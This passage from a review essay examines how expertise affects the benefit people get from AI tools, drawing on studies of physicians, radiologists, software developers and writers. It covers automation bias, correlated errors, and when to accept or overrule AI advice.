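With help, the three less expert groups all scored between 83 and 85 per cent, close to the 83 per cent that the same system had scored by itself on earlier cases. The cases were different, so the match could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if many of the doctors simply accepted the system's recommendation. If they did, their improvement would last only while the system was available and right. The doctors worked from written cases, without the time pressure of an emergency room.

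In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Hongbin Yu, Tian Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five cases each of rare blood diseases. The physicians first diagnosed each case alone, then saw ten suggestions from a ChatGPT model, and then read the model's reasoning. The less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate, while the specialists did not. But when the correct disease was missing from the model's list, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. In an earlier test on 158 patient records, the best model left out the correct disease about 30 per cent of the time.

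### When the user has to supply the judgement

A support assistant responds to a problem that a customer has already described. But a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, writes code and runs commands by itself, needs someone to say what to build, decide when the work is finished and notice if it has gone wrong.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made roughly 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do the work.

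A Claude model read each session and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating applied to the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about a new programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used that language could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and spotting the case it got wrong.

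Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and there was firm evidence for it, such as the code passing its tests. Novices met that standard in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the difference was between novices and intermediates, so a working knowledge of the subject apparently mattered more than mastery.

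Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Some of this difference comes from the kind of work experts do. When Anthropic compared similar tasks and users, each step up the five-point scale was associated with only 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output.

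Knowledge of the subject seemed to help when sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Novices still reached verified success in 4 per cent of these sessions and experts in 15 per cent. Novices gave up on 19 per cent of them with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Someone who knows what a correct sales report should contain can tell the agent which figure is wrong, while a novice may only be able to say that the report looks strange.

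The study's weakness is that a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise it used was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Suppose two people know equally little about databases, but one asks for something easy. That session goes smoothly, Claude has nothing to correct, and the user may be rated more expert. Success would then have raised the expertise rating, when the study is supposed to show the effect of expertise on success.

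Experts may also leave more evidence of success, for example by asking for tests or saving finished work in a form that Anthropic could count. This can't explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on a looser measure that did not require such evidence. They achieved at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. But the looser measure depends on how the model rated the transcript. Anthropic checked some of the ratings against automatic activity logs. It also compared them with the ratings of a stronger model, which agreed in most sessions but could have made the same mistakes when reading the same transcripts.

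The figures also include no comparison with people working without AI. Experts would presumably succeed more often than novices without Claude too, so the figures show only that a gap remains when both use it. A novice who succeeds 15 per cent of the time with Claude may have gained a lot if they could not have written the program at all without it.

The comparison between occupations suggests that many people gained in this way. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. Few lawyers or salespeople could come that close to professional programmers without the agent. It appears to make up for much of what these users don't know about programming, but not for what they don't know about the problem they want to solve.

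People who have used an AI tool for longer also tend to get better results from it. In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (2026) looked at conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for factors such as the user's country and choice of model.

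Long-standing users may have learned how to get better answers. They were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and less likely to hand it over entirely. But people who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it, and early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. Claude also judged these conversations. Even if practice explains the whole difference, that difference is much smaller than the gap between novices and everyone else in the coding sessions, although the two studies measured success differently.

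### Experienced developers in 2025 and 2026

Measuring how much AI adds for experts requires a comparison with the same kind of work done without it, which Anthropic's sessions don't provide. METR made that comparison in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

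The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour and had to finish every task to their project's usual standard.

Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

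Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for replies and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

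The developers' expertise was probably part of the problem. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. They also had unwritten knowledge of their projects, such as why an odd piece of code had to stay as it was, that the AI could not use. Becker and colleagues warn that the study was too small to firmly establish any single cause. They also say that AI might well have sped up developers who were starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

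The 19 per cent figure is outdated because it comes from models that are long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when developers had started to use more capable coding agents, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part.

| Developers | AI tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
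| The original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means the work went faster. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a large speedup, no effect or a slight slowdown. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, but it calls the data an unreliable signal of how much.

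The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. If the tasks that AI speeds up most are left out, the estimated time saving will be too small.

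METR had also cut the pay to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made people less willing to do slow work by hand. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial admits to having also withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The slowdown across all of the developers' work may therefore have been smaller than the 19 per cent measured in that trial.

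These developers were skilled and worked on their own projects, yet many turned down paid tasks to avoid working without AI. They do not fit the idea that experts skip AI on familiar work. One compared going back to the old way of coding to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But their preference does not prove that AI saved them time, since the developers in the first trial had liked it while it was slowing them down.

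Later measurements suggest larger time savings but rely on weaker methods. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. By this comparison, Claude Code made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is much lower.

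One reason is that people use AI for work they otherwise wouldn't have done. For example, an agent might take ten minutes to build an interactive chart that would take a researcher a day to build by hand. The apparent saving is almost a full day, but the researcher might never have spent a day on that chart. Epoch AI, another research group, makes the same point about estimates based on the code that AI produces.

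METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in an earlier trial, reported the smallest increase in value. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

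Estimates of speed may also leave out work that AI-written code creates later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company's developers for 28 months, until AI tools were writing most of their code. It cites research in which code written by agents was rewritten more often and maintenance fell to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI's help had no more trouble maintaining it than code written without AI.

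It is also unclear whether novice or experienced developers gain more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites field experiments in which AI raised output by 26 per cent on average, and by more among developers new to their company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites other research in which experienced developers made most of the gains. The field experiments tested tools that complete code or answer questions, so their results may not apply to agents that carry out whole tasks.

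### When help is redundant

AI help is redundant when the person could have done the work as well and as easily without it. Being familiar with a task makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted support chats by topic and found that AI shortened chats about the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, by about 10 per cent. It shortened chats about moderately rare topics by 14 per cent. It shortened those about the rarest topics by only 11 per cent, perhaps because the assistant had few past chats on them to learn from.

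The assistant also saved workers more time on topics they had less experience with. When the researchers adjusted for how common each topic was across the company, AI shortened chats by 15 per cent on the topics a worker had dealt with least and by 10 per cent on those they had dealt with most.

One reason may be that the support workers did not have to write prompts. Their assistant suggested replies during the chat, which they could use with a single click. In the chatbot experiments on simple tasks, prompting took long enough to make the work slower. So a suggestion that is useful when it appears automatically may not be worth stopping to ask for. Automatic suggestions may, however, distract people who already know what to write.

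Experts may also want a tool to do work they already know how to do. A developer may know exactly how to fix a program and still need a day to write the code. In early 2025, checking and repairing the AI's code took more time than it saved. As models make fewer mistakes, the same developer can save time even with the same knowledge of the project. A doctor choosing between stroke treatments has much less work to hand over, because a tool that recommends a treatment saves almost no work once the doctor knows the right one.

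Sometimes rules, rather than a lack of knowledge, limit what people can do. Alibaba's assistant helped staff identify problems faster and raised their average ratings, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. Company rules still determined which solutions staff could offer, so even a perfect diagnosis could not get a customer a refund that the rules did not allow.

Average results can also make help look redundant when it is occasionally very important. A radiologist might learn nothing from an AI tool on 99 scans, but on the next the tool might mark a tumour the radiologist had missed. A study with two experts, or one that measured only speed, would probably record no benefit.

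## Accepting or overruling the AI's answer

Whether a user should accept or overrule an AI's answer depends on how often the user is right, how often the AI is right, and how well the user can tell when the AI is wrong.

### What switching does to accuracy

Suppose a user answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer and may switch to it. The user's first answer is right with probability p. The AI is right with probability q, whether or not the user was. If the user starts out wrong and the AI is right, the user switches with probability a. If the user starts out right and the AI is wrong, the user switches with probability b. The user's final accuracy is then

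p + (1 − p)q·a − p(1 − q)·b

The middle term is the share of cases in which the user adopts a correction, and the last term is the share in which the user gives up a right answer for a wrong one. The formula assumes that users keep any answer the AI agrees with, and that they never reach the right answer when both they and the AI start out wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls *a* "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − *b* "relative self-reliance". An ideal user would score 1 on both.

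Someone who always follows the AI ends up exactly as accurate as the AI. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a novice who is right 60 per cent of the time gains 32 percentage points from corrected mistakes and loses 12 from abandoning right answers. The novice's accuracy rises to 80 per cent, which halves their errors. An expert who is right 95 per cent of the time gains only 4 points and loses 19, so their accuracy falls to 80 per cent and their errors quadruple.

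| Final accuracy | Novice (p = 0.60) | Expert (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Always follows, q = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Switches only when the AI is right, q = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Always follows, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches only when the AI is right, q = 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.9995 |

Experts have less reason to ignore the AI as models improve. If the AI's accuracy, q, is 0.99, an expert who ignores it makes five errors in 100 cases, while one who always follows it makes one. When the expert and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the expert is right 83 per cent of the time if q = 0.8, but only 16 per cent of the time if q = 0.99.

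Most people follow the AI some of the time, so the outcome depends on the ratio of a to b. With q = 0.8, the expert benefits only if they are at least 4.75 times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a right answer. With q = 0.99, the expert benefits even if they are only about one-fifth as likely. The novice needs very little judgement to benefit in either case.

These figures are averages, though. An AI that is right 99 per cent of the time overall may do much worse on rare diseases, and an expert who knows which cases it tends to get wrong can still have good reason to overrule it.

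### When the user and the AI make the same mistakes

The formula treats the user's errors and the AI's as independent, but some cases are hard for both. If w is the share of cases that both get wrong, final accuracy becomes

p + (1 − p − w)a − (1 − q − w)b

Always following the AI still gives an accuracy of q, and always ignoring it still gives p, but good judgement can add less when the expert and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. With p = 0.95, q = 0.8 and independent errors, both are wrong in one case in 100, so an expert who always chose the right answer when either had it could reach 0.99. If both are wrong in four cases in 100, the AI can correct only one of the expert's five errors, and the limit falls to 0.96.

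Correlated errors also make agreement between the expert and the AI less reassuring. On yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right 99 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. With the correlated errors, it is right 95 per cent of the time, which is no better than the expert alone.

How often physicians and models make the same errors varies by task. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that when a language model left the correct diagnosis off its list, individual physicians named it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Physicians had much less to add in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly right on 36 of 40 cases. Senior physicians working alone were mostly right on 23, and the model was right on all of those. The model and both groups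 of physicians in the study were mostly wrong on the remaining four cases.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. The researchers prompted the models to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or use different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

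People's errors can also become correlated with the AI's once they work together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that this may happen even if a doctor and a model err independently when researchers test them separately. A doctor who reads the model's diagnosis before examining the evidence may never form the independent first answer that the formula assumes.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

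Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. There was no real AI, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

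| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong. But even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

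Sánchez points out that a system with 12 errors in 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we cannot tell from the results how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without one.

Other studies did include unaided readings. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten professional British breast-screening readers viewed 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, an increase in errors of omission.

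In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers did better than less experienced ones when an AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so the estimate for each experience level depends on very few people.

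### Residents and a language model's risk estimates

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents gave a BI-RADS score and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

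The ten residents in their first three years of training made correct recommendations 77.3 per cent of the time when the AI estimate was right, but only 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. In cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 per cent. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. Their accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7 per cent with right estimates and 89.3 per cent with wrong ones.

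The advanced residents could tell the AI's good estimates from its bad ones, rather than distrusting it in general. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in its estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The early-stage residents were much less able to do this, with medians of 4 and 3.

A few years of training seem to have protected these residents better than long experience protected Dratsch's radiologists, possibly because the residents read written descriptions of the images, which may have made a wildly wrong percentage easy to notice. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, and had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

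The study did not test residents without AI, and some of the juniors' difficulty came from a lack of knowledge. Even when shown a correct estimate, they gave the right BI-RADS category in only 44 per cent of cancer cases.

Knowing about AI may not protect people from wrong AI advice the way knowing about breast cancer does. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no added errors. The trial had no comparison group without the training, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

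### Copying the AI or making the same mistake

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had an AI produce a diagnosis in every consultation but displayed it in only some of them. They could therefore estimate how often doctors copied the AI's wrong diagnosis and how often doctors would have reached it anyway.

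Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. For each patient, a computer randomly decided whether the doctor would see an AI assistant, which listened to the conversation and displayed likely diagnoses and questions to ask. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among up to three possibilities 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations with it also took 10.7 per cent longer.

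When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40 per cent) where it was hidden. Most of the matches in the visible group would therefore probably have occurred even if the doctors had not seen the suggestion. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

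When the AI's diagnosis was right, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 64 per cent of consultations if the AI's was hidden and 82 per cent if it was visible. Showing the AI's diagnosis raised agreement by about 18 percentage points whether it was right or wrong. Doctors were still more accurate overall when they could see it, because it was right more often than wrong.

### Trained tutors and lay people

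According to Wolczynski, earlier research found that experts tend to reject good AI advice and novices tend to accept bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people, but its results also show why the pattern can be misleading.

Both groups completed a short training module, then judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. They judged some responses without help and others with a label from GPT-4. The researchers arranged for the labels to be right 80 per cent of the time.

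| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Error rate when the AI was right: alone, then with the label | 25.1%, then 20.6% | 22.3%, then 13.4% |
| Error rate when the AI was wrong: alone, then with the label | 51.6%, then 66.0% | 53.6%, then 75.5% |

The label misled lay people more often than tutors, but lay people also gained more from it. Per 100 judgements, it corrected about seven of their errors and added about four. For tutors, it corrected between three and four and added about three. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label, which would have made them 80 per cent accurate.

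The tutors, whose average age was 22, were experts by training, but working alone they were no more accurate than the lay people. Their training therefore gave them no good reason to overrule the AI more often. A group with the same habits but 95 per cent accuracy would have been right to overrule it often.

The tutors' errors were also correlated with the AI's. Working alone, tutors were wrong on about half of the items that the AI got wrong and about a quarter of the rest. If the errors had been independent, a tutor who always knew when to switch to the AI's answer could have reached 94 per cent accuracy. Because the errors overlapped, the limit was 90 per cent.

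When the AI added a written explanation, people accepted more of its labels, both right and wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar result for advice that came with extra detail and explanations. People followed right advice 77.4 per cent of the time, up from 67.8 per cent with the plain version, but overruled wrong advice 35.4 per cent of the time, down from 43.8 per cent. Their decisions improved overall because the AI was right in three-quarters of cases and they accepted more of its advice.

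The way an AI's answer is presented also affects whether specialists accept it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, most of them with GPT-4's help. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it about 30 per cent of the time if they saw it alone or with step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a ranked list of five possibilities, they adopted the wrong first entry 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Only a few of the 20 cases had wrong diagnoses, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that an expert's willingness to accept a wrong answer isn't fixed.

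### The same result from an AI and from a dipstick

In most experiments, doctors who reject an AI's advice may simply doubt its accuracy. To address this, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, kept a test's stated accuracy the same and changed its label. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. In half the design, the result was labelled as a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool, and in the other half as a urine dipstick test, which physicians use routinely.

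The dipstick and the AI tool supposedly both detected 80 per cent of infections and cleared 60 per cent of patients without one. Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 41 per cent less after an AI result. Of the physicians with the AI tool, 34.1 per cent barely changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 6.7 per cent of those with the dipstick.

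The physicians who ignored the AI did not appear to be better doctors with less need for it, since their clinics' records showed similar antibiotic prescribing and similar rates of avoidable hospital stays. The two groups also differed little in age and sex. The clearest difference was that the clinics of those who ignored the AI made less use of technology such as video consultations. In their comments, these physicians expressed distrust of the tool or complained that they could not see how it worked.

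Physicians who did use the AI made a subtler mistake, which was to give its positive and negative results equal weight on average. With the accuracy that Huang and colleagues specified, a positive result should double the odds of infection, and a negative result should cut them to a third. A physician who starts at 50 per cent should therefore go up to 67 or down to 25. Physicians did roughly that with the dipstick, but with the AI the average physician's change was equivalent to going up to 65 or down to 35. They were also 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Medical schools teach doctors that this dipstick is better at ruling infection out than at confirming it, and apparently physicians did not realise that the same accuracy figures made this true of the AI too.

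In a later part of the experiment, physicians saw both the AI result and the dipstick result. Huang and colleagues told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added no new information. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the two results were independent. In comparable cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled prescriptions. This is the problem of correlated errors again, since two sources that share information provide less evidence than two independent ones.

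The physicians responded to invented patients and an invented tool. They may also have doubted that a new AI was as accurate as the survey stated, which would be reasonable in real life. However, the effect was about the same among physicians who thought real dipsticks were less accurate than the survey stated.

In other research, labeling an answer as AI-written has sometimes affected how physicians respond to it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), physicians rated AI-written answers as less accurate and less complete when they knew an AI had written them. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

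### Whether experience predicts who benefits

Several of these studies suggest that less able users gain the most from AI. In the Madrid trial, the quarter of doctors who did worst without the assistant gained 34.8 percentage points with it, while the best quarter had no measurable gain. The assistant also raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest.

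Feiyang Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, give a strong reason to distrust comparisons of how much AI helps weaker and stronger doctors. A doctor who has bad luck on the cases without AI looks weak. The doctor's luck will probably be more ordinary on the next set of cases, and the AI will seem to have caused the improvement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cusacovich and colleagues used the same unaided consultations to rank the doctors and to measure their gains, so some of the pattern may come from luck, and they call these results exploratory.

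Feiyang Yu and colleagues analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI, across 324 patient cases and 15 kinds of finding. Radiologists gave the probability of each finding, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct figure on a scale from 0 to 100. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more from AI when the researchers measured skill and the effect of AI on the same cases, but the relationship between skill and benefit was no longer significant when they used a separate set of cases for each.

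The effect of AI varied between radiologists, from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. For comparison, their average error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. But years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Radiologists who were better without AI were usually still better with it.

The AI's effect on radiologists' accuracy depended on whether it was right. Their error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct figure, but rose by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Such large AI errors were very rare, but radiologists often failed to recognise them.

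These results are the best evidence against assuming that AI helps novices but not experts. They are still compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding, because the two studies measured different things. An experienced radiologist may accept fewer wrong suggestions but also make fewer errors for the AI to correct, so the net benefit can be the same as for a less experienced colleague. The comparison was between qualified radiologists with up to six years' experience and those with more, so it provides little evidence about trainees.

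Reviews that pool many studies don't show a consistent advantage for either group. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement from AI for junior or senior radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior clinicians with AI did worse than seniors with AI only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan. In the study of rare orthopaedic diseases, senior physicians gained nearly as much as their juniors. With the model's help, the seniors got 10 more of the 40 cases mostly right, and the intermediate group got 11 more.

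### Warranted distrust and overconfidence

Users should overrule an AI when they are more likely than the AI to be right in the cases where they disagree. If they know nothing else about a case, they should follow whichever is more accurate overall, even if their errors and the AI's are correlated. By that rule, the tutors should have deferred to the AI, because its label was right about two-thirds of the time when a tutor's own judgement would have conflicted with it.

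But users often know something the AI doesn't. Huang and colleagues note that when physicians have information the AI lacks, departing from its recommendation is not necessarily an error. A family doctor may have watched a patient struggle to climb onto the examination table, while the AI has only the patient's record. The doctor may then be much more likely than usual to be right about that patient.

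A tool's record can also justify distrust. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. Independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms, so a nurse who had learned to doubt the alerts would have been right.

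The best sign that distrust of an AI is warranted is that it is selective. The advanced radiology residents lost confidence in the AI only when its estimate was wrong. The tutors overruled more wrong labels than lay people did, but also more right ones, which looks more like a general reluctance to accept the AI's answers.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures overconfidence as the number of answers people think they got right minus the number they did get right. A tutor who thinks 18 of 20 judgements were correct when only 14 were has a score of +4. That tutor expects to be right 90 per cent of the time but is right only 70 per cent of the time, and so will wrongly overrule an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. The quiz players who rejected correct AI answers mostly did so when they were confident in their own.

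The Danish physicians seem to have had a different problem. More than three-quarters wanted to see the dipstick result for themselves, but fewer than 30 per cent thought they could interpret it better than the AI. Those who ignored the AI mostly said they doubted the tool, so they may have underestimated q without overestimating p. Showing such physicians their own past errors would probably do little to change their minds, but evidence of how the tool performs on their patients might do more.

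People can learn how accurate an AI is if they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few questions when they received feedback after each one. The researchers caution that such prompt and clear feedback may be uncommon outside experiments.

Feedback on whether the AI was right matters especially when the model changes. Suppose a physician learned to overrule a tool that was right 80 per cent of the time, and a new version is right 99 per cent of the time. Over 20 cases with confirmed diagnoses, the old version would typically have made four errors and the new one probably none, which would give the physician good evidence of the improvement. Without confirmed diagnoses, the physician would see only that the tool still disagreed with them, and might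 take each disagreement as another mistake by the tool.

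## Working from an AI draft

A doctor can accept or overrule an AI's diagnosis in a single decision. A drafted letter or report contains many smaller claims. The person responsible for it mostly edits instead of composing, and can keep some claims, change others and add what is missing.

Someone writing a reply to a patient has to decide what the patient needs to know, recall it and put it in order. An AI draft supplies all of this before the user has formed a view. The user can still change anything, but starts from the draft's choice of points, its order and its degree of certainty.

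In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a GPT-4o draft. One said that when writing from scratch, they worried, "Am I forgetting something?" With a draft, the work was reading a long text and deciding what to add or delete. People have less reason to wonder what they have forgotten when the text already looks complete.

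Sánchez considers it plausible that confident, well-written text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

### A wrong sentence and a missing one

One draft in the cataract study included advice to eat nothing for six hours before surgery. That advice suits general anaesthesia, but surgeons usually remove cataracts under local anaesthetic. One doctor pointed out that these patients need to fast for only two hours and can have a light breakfast.

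Suppose a patient who takes insulin asks about breakfast on the day of the operation. The AI drafts a polite letter that gives the six-hour fasting rule but doesn't mention insulin. A trainee shortens the letter, makes the greeting warmer and deletes a repeated sentence. Each change improves the letter, but the patient still gets the wrong rule. The trainee may remember the six-hour rule from another surgical ward, which makes the draft look right.

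An experienced eye surgeon reviewing an AI draft of a patient's fasting instructions changes "six hours" to "two". But the surgeon could still miss that the draft doesn't mention insulin, which can make fasting dangerous. To notice the omission, the surgeon has to think about the patient as well as the text. A surgeon writing from scratch might have started with the patient's diabetes.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) identifies the risk that clinicians will have extra work if they have to rewrite a draft heavily, and the risk that they will send weak passages to the patient if they leave them unedited.

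### Planning and writing at a fintech company

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI helps people do work that normally belongs to another occupation. The experiment involved 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology company that publishes investing articles on its website. Twelve were web analysts who regularly wrote those articles. Another 26 were marketing specialists who understood the writers' work but had never done it. The other 40 were technologists, such as software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

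Participants first planned an article, including its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tools, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores.

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
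| Planning without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Planning with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Writing with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.38 |

With AI, the marketing specialists and the technologists both caught up with the web analysts at the planning stage, but only the marketing specialists caught up at the writing stage. The technologists scored 3.42 at writing without AI, so AI did not improve the quality of their work. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives 3.42 as their score with AI, but either figure leaves them more than half a point behind the web analysts.

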